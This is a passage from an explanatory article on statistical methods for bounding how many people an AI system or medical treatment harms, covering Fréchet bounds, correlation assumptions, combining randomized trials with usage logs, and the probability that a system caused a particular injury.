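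Monotonicity is harder to defend for the tutor version, even though its average effect on test scores was about zero. If the average effect were exactly zero, gains and losses would cancel out, so a tutor that lowered nobody's score would have raised nobody's either, despite more than doubling the number of practice problems students solved. It is easier to believe that some students learned from the hints and others relied on them. Asking the students would not settle this, because those who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

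Other experiments have found both benefit and harm. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those who received no help. The assumption that AI helps no one would be false there. According to Jin and Egami's summary, a randomized experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues at a global consulting firm found that access to AI can make highly skilled consultants less productive on challenging intellectual tasks, so skill evidently does not guarantee that people will ignore bad advice.

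Clinicians could also ignore AI Consult, but a developer could not conclude from this that it harms no one, because a green signal could reassure a clinician who would otherwise have looked again. The assumption that it helps no one is no more believable, since the system was built to catch mistakes.

### Assuming that the two outcomes are independent

Independence means that knowing how a person would do with the system tells us nothing about how the same person would do without it. The share of people who do badly with the system and well without it is then the product of the two separate probabilities:

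harm rate = p1(1 − p0)

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, give an example in which the independence assumption holds by construction. A player can switch from a game with a 1/6 chance of death to a separate game with a 1/7 chance. The probability that the player would die in the new game but survive the old one is 1/7 × 5/6 = 5/42, or about 12%. The probability of the reverse is 6/42. The switch lowers the risk of death by only 1/42, but the two games would give different results for 11 of 42 players.

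They then describe a medical case with the same numbers. One antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the 1/7 who have a different condition. If the two conditions occur independently, 5/42 of all patients would die with the second antidote but live with the first. Here researchers could test the independence assumption by screening people for both conditions, without giving anyone an antidote. If everyone with the second condition also had the first, switching to the second antidote would kill nobody who would have lived with the first.

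Independence is unlikely when the same cause can produce the adverse outcome under both conditions. For example, some patients are so ill that treatment at a primary care clinic would probably fail with or without an AI aid. With AI Consult's failure rates, independence would mean that treatment fails both with and without the aid for only 0.044% of patients (2.2% × 2.0%). The harm rate would then be about 2.2%, and the aid would have caused 98% of the failures in its arm.

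Data on people's characteristics can sometimes refute independence. In the earlier example, half of the users had a 10% risk and half had a 90% risk, with or without the system. Assuming independence across all users gives a harm rate of 50% × 50% = 25%, but the bounds based on each group's risk allow at most 10%. Without such data, independence always fits a trial's results, because p1(1 − p0) lies within the Fréchet bounds.

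### Varying the correlation

An analyst can avoid choosing between these extremes by varying the strength of the link between the two outcomes and reporting how the harm rate changes. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) does this with the correlation ρ between Y(1) and Y(0), which is zero if the outcomes are independent and positive if people who do badly with the system also tend to do badly without it.

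The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. Let d again be the share of people who do badly either way. Independence would make d equal to p1p0, and ρ measures the departure from that value:

ρ = (d − p1p0) / √[p1(1 − p1)p0(1 − p0)]

Solving for d and subtracting it from p1 gives

harm rate = p1(1 − p0) − ρ√[p1(1 − p1)p0(1 − p0)]

A higher correlation means a lower harm rate. Here p1 and p0 restrict the correlation to a narrower range than −1 to 1, because no response type can have a negative share. The ends of that range correspond to the Fréchet bounds. The table applies the formula to AI Consult and to the two outcomes from the study of chatbots as medical assistants, ignoring sampling error.

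| | AI Consult: treatment failure | Chatbots: no relevant condition named | Chatbots: wrong course of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 and p0 | 2.2% and 2.0% | 65.5% and 53% | 57% and 57% |
| Possible values of ρ | −0.02 to 0.95 | −0.68 to 0.77 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Harm rate at the highest ρ | 0.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Harm rate at ρ = 0.5 | 1.1% | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Harm rate at ρ = 0 (independence) | 2.2% | 30.8% | 24.5% |
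| Harm rate at the lowest ρ | 2.2% | 47% | 43% |

Estimates from the same AI Consult data thus range from 0.2% to 2.2%, depending on an assumption that can't be checked with the trial's data. The highest correlation corresponds to "helps no one" in all three columns, because p1 is at least as high as p0, and to "harms no one" for a system that lowers the average risk. Monotonicity is therefore an extreme assumption about the correlation, although people often treat it as a neutral starting point.

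Wu and colleagues argue that experienced practitioners can often give a rough range for ρ, or at least its sign. A patient's general health, for example, affects the outcome under either treatment, which makes a positive correlation likely. If ρ is at least zero, the harm rate is at most p1(1 − p0). This lowers the upper bound for the wrong course of action from 43% to 24.5%, but makes almost no difference for AI Consult, because the correlation can hardly be negative when an outcome is rare in both arms.

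Assuming an upper limit on ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, can raise the lower bound on the harm rate, even for a treatment that works on average. Wu and colleagues discuss a trial of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, in 1,690 patients. US regulators approved the drug in 2001, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. About 25% of patients given the drug died within 28 days (p1), compared with 31% of the control group (p0). With these death rates, the drug killed nobody who would otherwise have lived only if ρ was about 0.86, its highest possible value. If ρ was 0.5, about 7% of all patients would die with the drug but survive without it. The drug also raised the rate of serious bleeding by 1.5 percentage points, which was a specific reason to doubt that it harmed no one.

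This method is weak because experts have never seen a pair of outcomes either, and few people have an intuition for a correlation between two yes-or-no events. For rare outcomes, it may help to ask instead what share of the patients whose treatment failed with the system would also have had it fail without the system. For AI Consult, ρ = 0.5 corresponds to about 49%, independence to 2% and "helps no one" to 91%. Clinicians who review the failed cases could at least discuss this share, although their answers would still be judgments about something that did not happen. A simulator that replays cases with and without the system also builds in a correlation through the way it generates the two outcomes.

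### Assuming independence among similar people

A milder assumption is that the two outcomes are independent among people with the same recorded characteristics. Doctors might expect older patients to do worse under either treatment, for example, but assume that no link remains among patients of the same age and health. Wu and colleagues credit this approach to a 2013 paper by Shen and colleagues. The harm rate is then

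E[p1(X)(1 − p0(X))]

where X stands for the recorded characteristics and E is the average over everyone, as before. For the users with 10% and 90% risks, the formula gives 10% × 90% = 9% in each group, and so 9% overall. That is well below the 25% that independence across all users would give, because the difference between the groups already accounts for much of the link between the two outcomes.

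The result depends on which characteristics the researchers recorded. In the example of the AI assistant at work, ignoring workers' experience gives a harm rate of 20% × 80% = 16%. Splitting the workers by experience gives 30% × 90% = 27% for the experienced ones and 10% × 70% = 7% for the new ones, an average of 17%. Recording another characteristic, such as fatigue, could change the figure again. The assumption can hold for one list of characteristics without holding for a shorter or longer one.

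This number lies within the Fréchet bounds for every group, so the data used to calculate it can never refute it. Only more detailed data could. If an unrecorded factor pushes both of a person's outcomes in the same direction, the formula overstates the harm rate. Wu and colleagues simulated people whose outcomes depended partly on an unrecorded trait, and calculated the true harm rate from the simulated pairs of outcomes. When the trait had a strong influence, the true rate was 7.75%, but assuming independence given the recorded characteristics implied 16.0%. With a weaker influence, the figures were 9.34% and 14.5%.

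In 2018, Yin and colleagues tried to account for hidden traits by including one in their model. They assumed that the two outcomes are independent among people who share the same recorded characteristics and hidden trait. Because nobody measures the trait, the method also needs a specific mathematical form for the model. The method therefore replaces the assumption that researchers have recorded everything relevant with an assumption about how something unrecorded works, which may be no easier to defend.

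### Using partial knowledge of causes

Researchers may know something about how a system works without knowing enough to determine the correlation. They can express this knowledge in a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows how to use an incomplete diagram.

The method starts with a table of unknown probabilities, one for each combination of potential outcomes, recorded characteristics and use of the system. Each known fact restricts the table. For example, the probabilities must add up to 100% and reproduce the results of the trial. A computer then searches for the lowest and highest harm rates that satisfy every restriction. An analyst could combine characteristics from different datasets, such as results split by age in one and by experience in another. If no table satisfies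 all the restrictions, at least one assumption is wrong or the figures contain errors.

The diagram may also include a mediator, a step through which the system affects the outcome. For a clinical aid, the mediator could be the clinician's choice of treatment. If the aid can affect patients only through that choice, and changes it for 1% of them, then it harms at most 1% of patients, even if 10% have the adverse outcome. That assumption may be false, because the aid might also affect patients by lengthening the visit or changing what the clinician tells them.

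Xie and Li tested the method on 1,000 simulated populations for each diagram, assuming that the analyst had both experimental data and records of ordinary use. The table shows the average distance between the bounds.

| Information used | Six characteristics, recorded separately | One characteristic and one mediator |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 39.7 points | 28.3 points |
| Best single characteristic | 32.5 points | 24.2 points |
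| Everything available | 31.7 points | 23.1 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the first characteristic, and the range remains wide even with all the information. Adding a mediator also makes the calculation harder, because the search may stop at a local optimum and miss a more extreme value elsewhere. The reported range would then be too narrow and could exclude the true harm rate, so a developer who added a mediator would need to check that the search was complete.

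### Evidence from the exact odds of an experiment

All of the methods above add outside assumptions, but Christy and Kowalski argue that a randomized experiment already contains some evidence about how many of its participants were harmed. They treat the participants as a fixed group whose response types were settled before the experiment, so random assignment is the only source of chance. They then count how many of the possible assignments would have produced the observed results.

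In their example, a doctor has six patients who smoke and offers three of them, chosen at random, a payment if they quit. Two of those three quit, as does one of the three offered nothing. If continuing to smoke is the adverse outcome, its estimated rate is 1/3 with the offer (p1) and 2/3 without it (p0). Three combinations of response types match these rates, and the doctor could have chosen the three patients in 20 ways.

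| Harmed by the offer | Helped | Smoke either way | Quit either way | Assignments that give the observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 20 (60%) |

In the last row, the four helped patients quit if they get the offer, and the two harmed patients keep smoking if they get it. Two quitters among the three patients with the offer therefore means that the three were two helped patients and one harmed patient. There are six ways to choose the two helped patients and two ways to choose the harmed one, which makes twelve combinations. Each percentage is a likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed result if that row were true, not the probability that the row is true. The likelihood is highest when the offer harmed two patients, so Christy and Kowalski take that as the best estimate.

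Counting assignments can be informative because the response types affect how the results of the two arms vary together. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on two people. If one does badly either way and the other does well either way, every assignment produces exactly one adverse outcome. If the system harms one and helps the other, the experiment produces either two adverse outcomes or none. Repeating the experiment on the same people, with their response types unchanged, would eventually show which case applied. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of participants, so the counts of the four types are technically identified. But a real experiment happens only once, and a single result provides very little information about how the two arms vary together.

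Tests of whether an experiment includes both harmed and helped people have little ability to detect such a mixture. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, its chance of detecting a real mixture, averaged over populations similar to any given one, is at most 12.6%. With 100 participants, of whom the system harms at least five and helps at least five, the limit is 5.06%, about the same as ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. A test can do better against one exact combination. With 30 participants, the best test has a 31% chance of detecting a mixture of 18 people affected in one direction and 12 in the other, but it never detects a mixture of 17 and 13.

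In large experiments, the maximum likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed result most probable, is nearly always at one end of the Fréchet range, and p1 and p0 alone determine which end. It is at the lower end if both are above 50% or both are below, and at the upper end if they are on opposite sides. Whatever the true harm rates, a treatment that cuts the adverse outcome from 45% to 20% would appear to harm nobody, while one that cuts it from 70% to 20% would appear to harm 20% of people. For AI Consult, where both adverse outcome rates are far below 50%, the method would give the same answer as monotonicity.

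Christy and Kowalski's own applications show the same pattern. In a trial with 612 pregnant smokers, 23% quit when offered payment and 8% quit without it. Their best estimate is that the offer harmed nobody. When they raise the quit rates to 50% with payment and 36% without, the average effect stays at 14 percentage points, but the estimated harm rate rises from zero to 36%.

They describe the evidence as weak and report wide ranges around their estimates. For the real data on smokers, the 95% range runs from zero to 12% harmed. Their second application is an experiment with 115 people on whether to make organ donation the default. The best estimate is that 18% would agree to donate if they had to opt in but refuse if they had to opt out, with a 95% range of zero to 30%. Within the Fréchet range of zero to 21 people, the likelihood excludes only nine, and even nine makes the data only slightly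 less probable than the best estimate does.

Christy and Kowalski reply that they are choosing the best estimate of all four counts, not testing for monotonicity, and that weak evidence can still improve a decision. In *Starting Small* (2024), they report that in samples of 2 to 50 people, decision rules based on the likelihood can outperform a rule based on the Fréchet bounds by standard worst-case criteria. Chen and colleagues also show that some people's initial beliefs about monotonicity would not change whatever the experiment found. For six patients, the beliefs they construct rule out all but 7 of the 84 possible combinations of types. Christy and Kowalski answer by proving that beliefs that never change are extremely rare among all possible starting beliefs.

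That answers the claim that some reasonable observers would learn nothing, but not the objection that most would learn very little, since a belief can change with every result but only slightly. The likelihood also concerns only the people in the experiment, whereas developers and regulators usually care about future users. If the participants are a random sample from a very large population, both sides agree that the experiment provides no evidence about that population's harm rate beyond the Fréchet bounds.

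## What logged data from users' own choices add

AI developers usually have many more records of ordinary use than trial results. They can learn little about harm from these logs alone, because people chose for themselves whether to use the system. But combining the logs with a trial on the same population can narrow the range of possible harm rates, because users and non-users differ.

### What logs show without a trial

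Suppose that half of a population chooses to use an AI system and that 10% of each half has the adverse outcome. The system may have no effect on anyone, or people may know what suits them, in which case users would have done much worse without the system and non-users much worse with it.

Anyone the system would harm does badly with it and well without it. The harm rate therefore cannot exceed the share of people who used the system and did badly (5%) plus the share who did not use it and did well (45%), so it lies between zero and 50%. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) gives this range for any set of logs. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls the lower bound "vacuous" because it is always zero. It is zero because each person in the logs might have had the same outcome with or without the system.

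Logs alone do not even show whether the system is good or bad on average. In the example, p1 is at least 5%, because 5% of people used the system and did badly. It is at most 55%, which it would reach if every non-user would have done badly with the system. The same limits apply to p0, so the average effect could be anything from 50 points better to 50 points worse. This range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however many people are in the logs.

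### Combining the logs with a trial

Now suppose that in a trial on the same population, 30% of people have the adverse outcome with the system and 30% have it without the system. The trial results alone are consistent with any harm rate from zero to 30%.

Randomization gives the AI arm the same mix of people as the population, so half of its participants would have chosen the system anyway. According to the logs, 10% of people who choose the system do badly with it. Since 30% of the whole arm does badly, 50% of the other half must do badly. The same reasoning gives the percentage of people who choose the system who would do badly without it.

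| Group | Adverse outcomes with the system | Adverse outcomes without it | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the system | 10% (logs) | 50% (deduced) | 0% | 10% |
| Avoid the system | 50% (deduced) | 10% (logs) | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 30% (trial) | 30% (trial) | 20% | 30% |

People who avoid the system would do much worse with it, 50% against 10%, so it would harm at least 40% of them, or 20% of the population. The last two columns average the Fréchet bounds computed within each group, as in the earlier example of experienced and new workers. Here people's own choice separates the groups, and the trial did not need to record it. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, prove that the deduction works whenever there are two options and the trial and the logs describe the same population.

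Tian and Pearl's formula gives the bounds directly. Let q be the overall rate of adverse outcomes in ordinary use, which is 10% in the example. Let s be the share of people who either used the system and did badly or went without it and did well, which is 50%. The lower bound on the harm rate is the largest of these four numbers:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A share of people cannot be negative | 0% |
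| p1 − p0 | Extra adverse outcomes if everyone has the system instead of no one | 0% |
| p1 − q | Extra adverse outcomes if everyone has the system instead of choosing | 20% |
| q − p0 | Extra adverse outcomes if people choose instead of no one having the system | −20% |

The upper bound is the smallest of these:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Everyone harmed does badly with the system | 30% |
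| 1 − p0 | Everyone harmed does well without it | 70% |
| s | Everyone harmed either used the system and did badly or avoided it and did well | 50% |
| p1 − p0 + (1 − s) | Everyone helped is in the rest of the population, and the harm rate is the benefit rate plus p1 − p0 | 50% |

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) explains that the terms containing q treat ordinary use as one more policy to compare with the two in the trial. Giving the system to everyone changes nothing for those who already use it, so if adverse outcomes are more common than under ordinary use, the system must have harmed some of the people who would have avoided it. Similarly, if adverse outcomes are more common when people are free to choose than when nobody has the system, it must have harmed some of those who chose it. For example, if p1 and p0 are both 30% and q is 40%, at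 least 10% of the population are users whom the system harmed.

The lower bound therefore rises only when q falls outside the range between p0 and p1. A q outside that range also refutes monotonicity in both directions, even if the trial alone could not. If users and non-users were alike, q would be an average of p1 and p0, and the logs would add nothing. The logs are useful here because the two groups differ, which analysts normally treat as a source of bias.

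These formulas cover two options and a yes-or-no outcome. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proved that a similar set of formulas gives sharp bounds for any number of options and outcome levels. A developer could therefore use logs in which people choose between no AI, an old version of the AI and a new one, and outcomes are graded by severity.

### Mueller and Pearl's drug example

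Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, use imaginary drugs to show how much data on patients' own choices can add to a trial. In their simplest case, 10% of patients die in each arm of the trial, but everyone survives when patients choose for themselves. The drug must therefore kill 10% of patients and save another 10%, because if it had no effect, 10% would die whatever they chose. Each of those patients must also somehow know which option to avoid.

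Their main example is a drug for a deadly disease. The trial results are practically the same for men and women. In a survey of patients who were free to choose whether to take the drug, 70% of each sex took it, but there was a large difference between men's and women's results.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: deaths with the drug | 51% | 51% |
| Trial: deaths without it | 79% | 79% |
| Survey: deaths among those who took it | 30% | 73% |
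| Survey: deaths among those who avoided it | 30% | 30% |
| Harm rate from the trial alone | 0–21% | 0–21% |
| Harm rate from both sources | 21% | 0% |

For men, the survey raises the lower bound from zero to 21%. When men choose for themselves, 30% die, compared with 51% when they all get the drug, and the extra 21% must be men whom the drug kills. In the trial, only 21% of men survive without the drug, so the upper bound is also 21%. For women, the survey lowers the upper bound to zero. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman can take the drug without fear of harm but that a man faces a serious decision.

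The exact answers depend on extreme behavior. The same backward reasoning shows that every man who avoided the drug would have died with it, and every man who took it would have died without it. Sarvet and Stensrud remark that these patients were "exceptionally adept" at avoiding certain death. Dawid and Senn show that combining the sources gives a single harm rate only if, among people who make the same choice, at least one option would lead to the same outcome for all of them. When they keep the trial results but change the survey so that 29% of those who take the drug and 33% of those who avoid it survive, the harm rate lies between zero and 12%. That range is narrower than the trial's but does not establish that the drug harms anyone.

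### The choice as a measured characteristic

Mueller and Pearl argued that, because the drug in the example reduces deaths on average, only reasoning about each person's outcomes with and without the drug would detect the harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that this comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl used the survey to bound the harm rate but left it out of the analysis of average effects.

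According to the rejoinder, the informative variable is the treatment a person intends to take. The drug lowers the death rate from 100% to 30% among men who intend to take it and raises the rate from 30% to 100% among men who intend to avoid it. An analyst who compares these averages finds the harm and learns which men should not get the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that comparing these averages and bounding the harm rate always agree on whether the data reveal harm. If the trial and the logs can be combined, the lower bound on the harm rate is above zero exactly when the treatment is harmful on average for people who intend to use it or for those who intend to avoid it.

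The average effects also give the lower bound on harm. The drug raises deaths by 70 percentage points among the 30% of men who avoid it, so it would harm at least 30% × 70% = 21% of all men. Average effects do not rule out further harm within a group. On average, the system in the AI example greatly helps the users who choose it, but it could still harm up to 10% of them.

Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a marker, such as a gene, that identifies the men whom the drug would kill. They calculate that withholding the drug from those men would raise survival among men to 70%. But 70% of men in the survey already survived, so no marker could have improved on the choices they made themselves.

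### Recording the choice before randomizing

A trial can record intended choices by asking each participant which option they would choose before assigning the options at random. Researchers then compare outcomes separately for those who wanted the system and those who did not, which gives all four rates in the first table without any logs. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version for any decision-maker, human or machine, that interrupts the decision-maker just before it acts, records the choice it was about to make as its intention, and then randomizes.

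Shi, Fang and colleagues used this design in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The analysis included 944 people across two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen the AI, a difference that an analysis ignoring their choices would have missed.

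The study measured ratings, not a yes-or-no harm, so it does not give a harm rate. Participants also knew which partner they had been assigned, and disappointment at being refused the one they wanted may itself have lowered their ratings. A developer using this design would ask people what they want and then deny it to half of them, which may cause the same disappointment.

People may also say they would use a feature and then never open it. This makes the bounds wider but not false. Recording real attempts to use the feature should distinguish people who would use it from those who wouldn't better than asking a hypothetical question. Developers can also randomize people into three groups: one that gets the system, one that does not, and one that chooses. The third group supplies the logs, and randomization ensures that it comes from the same population as the other two.

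With an opt-in feature, the developer can record each click on "turn on" and then randomly grant or delay access. This shows how the feature affects people who want it. In the AI example, their rate of adverse outcomes would be 10% with the feature and 50% without it, so the feature harms at most 10% of them. But this trial doesn't measure the effect on people who never click. If its success led the developer to turn the feature on for everyone, the rate of adverse outcomes among the half who never click would rise from 10% to 50%. The developer would have to persuade some of them to join a trial to discover this beforehand.

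When a feature is on by default, the only visible choice is to turn it off. Many people who leave it on have never seen the setting, so their use is weak evidence of what they want. The formula still works, because it needs only a record of who used the feature and what happened to them, but it may add little. The term p1 − q cannot exceed the share of people who avoid the feature. If 2% turn it off, the logs can reveal harm to at most that 2%. Asking people what they prefer before the feature first appears would create more evenly sized groups.

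Many companies also keep a holdout group, a random set of users who do not get a new feature for several months. If everyone else can choose whether to use it, the comparison gives p0 and q but not p1. In the example, the company would see adverse outcomes in 30% of the holdout group and 10% of the others, and would probably call the feature a success. That is correct while the feature is optional, and the feature then harms at most 5% of the population, since only 5% used it and had adverse outcomes. But the comparison cannot show that making the feature compulsory would bring the rate back up to 30%.

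### When the trial and the logs do not match

The main risk in combining a trial with separate logs is that they may cover different populations. In the AI example, adverse outcomes occurred in 30% of people in both trial arms, and in 10% of both users and non-users in the logs. The same figures would appear if the system affected nobody and the trial had recruited people with three times the usual risk. The formula would then imply that the system harms at least 20% of people, when the true rate is zero.

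Randomization does not protect against this mistake. If a trial recruits unusually sick people, p1 and p0 both rise, and much of the error may cancel when we subtract one from the other. In p1 − q, only p1 comes from the trial, so the error does not cancel. Dawid and Senn find it implausible that either a trial or a set of logs represents the patients a doctor will treat, and even less plausible that the trial and the logs cover similar people. They cite TARGET, a trial of arthritis drugs with two nearly identical parts. Patients in the two parts differed at the start, and outcomes among those who took the same drug, lumiracoxib, also differed between the parts.

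Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show with an example how easily a mismatch between a trial and a survey could be mistaken for a discovery. In an imaginary vaccine trial, 47% of vaccinated people and 52% of unvaccinated people catch a virus. In a survey of people who chose for themselves, 80% catch it. The combined data imply that the vaccine protects between 33% and 41% of people, while the trial alone allows anything from 5% to 52%. The company can therefore claim that its vaccine works. But the benefit rate exceeds the harm rate by only five points, so the same data imply that between 28% and 36% of people catch the virus because of the vaccine. If a real company obtained these figures, a worse outbreak during the survey would be a more believable explanation.

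Tian and Pearl's paper provides a partial check on whether the trial and the logs match. The trial's p1 cannot be lower than the share of people in the logs who used the system and did badly, or higher than 100% minus the share who used it and did well. Similar limits apply to p0. A violation too large to be due to chance shows that the two sources do not match. Passing the check proves little. In the AI example, any p1 between 5% and 55% passes, and the vaccine figures pass too. If the trial recorded participants' intentions, a stricter test is whether those who wanted the system and got it did about as well as users in the logs.

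People's attitudes to AI can also affect who joins a trial. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which software developers submitted tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one (METR, 2026). Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which the choice to use AI was clearest, and METR judged its results unreliable. Logs from all developers would have contained a different mix of intentions about using AI.

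Intentions can also change during a study. Shi and colleagues found that talking with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had first asked for a human. Logs collected a year after a trial may therefore include many users who would have avoided the system during the trial.

The AI system may change too. METR's first experiment, in early 2025, found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. When ten of the same developers used newer tools in METR's later experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time, although the margin of error included zero. If a trial tests a new version and the logs come from an old one, part of p1 − q may be the difference between versions, which the formula would count as harm compared with having no AI. AI developers should record the version behind every outcome and combine only data from the same version.

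Missing outcomes can remove most of what the logs add. Suppose 20% of the people in the example's logs cannot be reached, and 10% of the rest had the adverse outcome. If all the missing people had it too, q would be 28%, and the lower bound would fall from 20% to 2%. Developers often have no outcome data for people who don't use their product, and without it they cannot calculate q. Trials also lose outcomes. In METR's experiment, some software developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them.

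Finally, one person's use of the system may affect other people's outcomes. In ordinary use, applicants who use an AI to write job applications may take interviews from those who don't, so non-users in the logs would do worse than if nobody had the AI. A small trial in a large job market would hardly affect the competition. The trial and the logs would then measure different outcomes for the same person, even if they covered the same population. Randomizing whole job markets, schools or clinics and recording choices within each can reduce this problem, but such trials need many more participants.

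### How many records the method needs

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate how much data the combined bounds require. To estimate each bound to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, a developer needs at most 1,921 trial participants and 1,921 logged records. An earlier method required 6,147 of each. With m participants split equally between the two arms and n logged records, the worst-case margin of error is

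1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n))

Even unlimited logs would reduce the required trial only to about 1,537 people. Cheng and colleagues also found in simulations that about 500 records from each source were enough to bring the average error below five points. That is a weaker standard, because the error in an individual study can be larger than the average. With 500 records from each source, the worst-case margin is almost ten points.

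Sampling error can make a system with no effect appear harmful. If the sources match, the true values of p1, p0 and q are equal for such a system, but their estimates will differ by chance. The estimated lower bound is zero only if p1 has the lowest estimate and p0 the highest, which is one of six possible orders. If the three estimates are independent and equally precise, the estimated bound will be above zero five times out of six. A developer should therefore look at the confidence interval for the lower bound, not just the estimate. The standard bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, fails when several terms are tied, so Cheng and colleagues provide a method for that case.

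A margin of five percentage points is too wide to be useful for rare outcomes. The AI Consult trial limited the possible harm rate to between 0.2% and 2.2%. If the adverse outcome rate is near 2%, estimating p1 − q to within half a percentage point would require about 6,300 patients in the AI arm and as many logged records, before allowing for clustering.

Li and Pearl show how to estimate beforehand whether logs are worth collecting. They assume that every value of q compatible with the trial is equally likely and calculate how far the lower bound would rise on average. They make a similar assumption about s for the upper bound. The expected improvement is largest when p1 and p0 are both 50%. For AI Consult's failure rates, their formulas give an average rise of about one percentage point in the lower bound and a fall of only 0.04 points in the upper bound. The estimate for the lower bound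 is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a failure rate near zero or 4% in ordinary use is as likely as one near 2%. For rare outcomes, logs may help to show that a system harms someone, but they can hardly lower the trial's upper bound.

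## Whether an AI system caused a particular injury

When someone is injured after using an AI system, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the system caused the injury. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the share of injured users who would have avoided the injury without the system. The harm rate is a different quantity because it is a share of everyone, including the many people who were never injured.

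Two invented systems with the same harm rate show the difference.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Users with the adverse outcome | 100 | 10,000 |
| Of these, users who would have avoided it without the system | 100 | 100 |
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability of necessity | 100% | 1% |

System A caused every injury among its users, while system B caused one in a hundred of the injuries among its users. The probability of necessity is an average over injured users. If each person has a fixed outcome with the system and a fixed outcome without it, the system either caused a given injury or did not, and a probability of 40% means it caused 40 of every 100 such injuries.

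### What a trial shows about injured users

In a randomized trial, everyone whom the system would harm belongs to the share p1 who do badly with it, so

probability of necessity = harm rate / p1

Dividing the Fréchet bounds on the harm rate by p1 gives the bounds that Tian and Pearl derived for this case:

max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

For AI Consult's failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, the lower bound is 1 − 2.0/2.2, or about 9% (7% using the unrounded counts). The upper bound is 100%, because 98% divided by 2.2% is far above one. The aid may have caused anywhere from fewer than ten to all 102 of the failures in its arm.

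The table adds two trials described earlier, again ignoring sampling error.

| Trial and adverse outcome | Highest harm rate | Lowest probability of necessity | Highest probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult: treatment failure | 2.2% | 9% | 100% |
| Pembrolizumab: severe adverse event | 34.2% | 2% | 51% |
| Chatbots: no relevant condition named | 47% | 19% | 72% |

AI Consult has by far the lowest upper bound on its harm rate and the widest range for the probability of necessity. When an outcome is rare, the system can have harmed only a small share of its users, but that share could still include every user who was injured. A developer who has shown that a system harms at most 2.2% of patients therefore still does not know from that result whether it caused a particular patient's treatment to fail.

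The upper bound falls below 100% only if p1 and p0 add up to more than 100%, and below 50% only if p0 is greater than 1 − p1/2. For example, if 80% of people are injured with a system and 80% are injured without it, the system caused at most a quarter of its users' injuries, because at most 20 of the 80 people injured in every 100 users would have avoided injury without it.

### Correcting for who chose the system

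Most claims will come from people who chose to use a system, and they may differ from those who avoided it. A trial and a set of logs from the same population can correct for this. Let q again be the overall rate of adverse outcomes in ordinary use and p0 the rate in the trial's baseline arm. Let u be the share of the population who used the system and did badly, and v the share who avoided it and did well. Tian and Pearl's bounds are then

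max(0, (q − p0)/u) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0 − v)/u)

The lower bound uses q − p0, the earlier minimum for the share of people who chose the system and were harmed by it. The upper bound starts from 1 − p0, the share of people who would do well without the system. Subtracting the non-users among them leaves the users who would have done well without it, and only they can have been harmed.

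Suppose that half of a population uses a system, and that 4% of users and 2% of non-users are injured. Comparing these rates directly suggests that the system caused at least half of its users' injuries. The results of the trial may raise or lower that figure.

| p0 in the trial | Users' risk without the system (deduced) | Lowest probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1% | 75% |
| 2.0% | 2% | 50% |
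| 2.5% | 3% | 25% |

In the last row, users were already at higher risk than non-users, so the system explains less of the difference between them. In the first row, users were already at lower risk, so the direct comparison understates the system's contribution. The upper bound is 100% in every row. A mismatch between the trial and the logs would undermine these figures as much as the earlier combined bounds.

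People's choices can also make the probability of necessity zero even when the harm rate is not. Mueller and Pearl's imaginary drug has a harm rate of 21% among men, but the men who chose to take it and died would all have died without it, so it caused none of their deaths.

### The rule that relative risk must exceed two

In most American civil cases, a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some courts have turned this standard into a rule about relative risk, which is p1 divided by p0. In a 1995 case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, a federal appeals court required statistical proof that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects, though it allowed that a smaller increase could be combined with other evidence.

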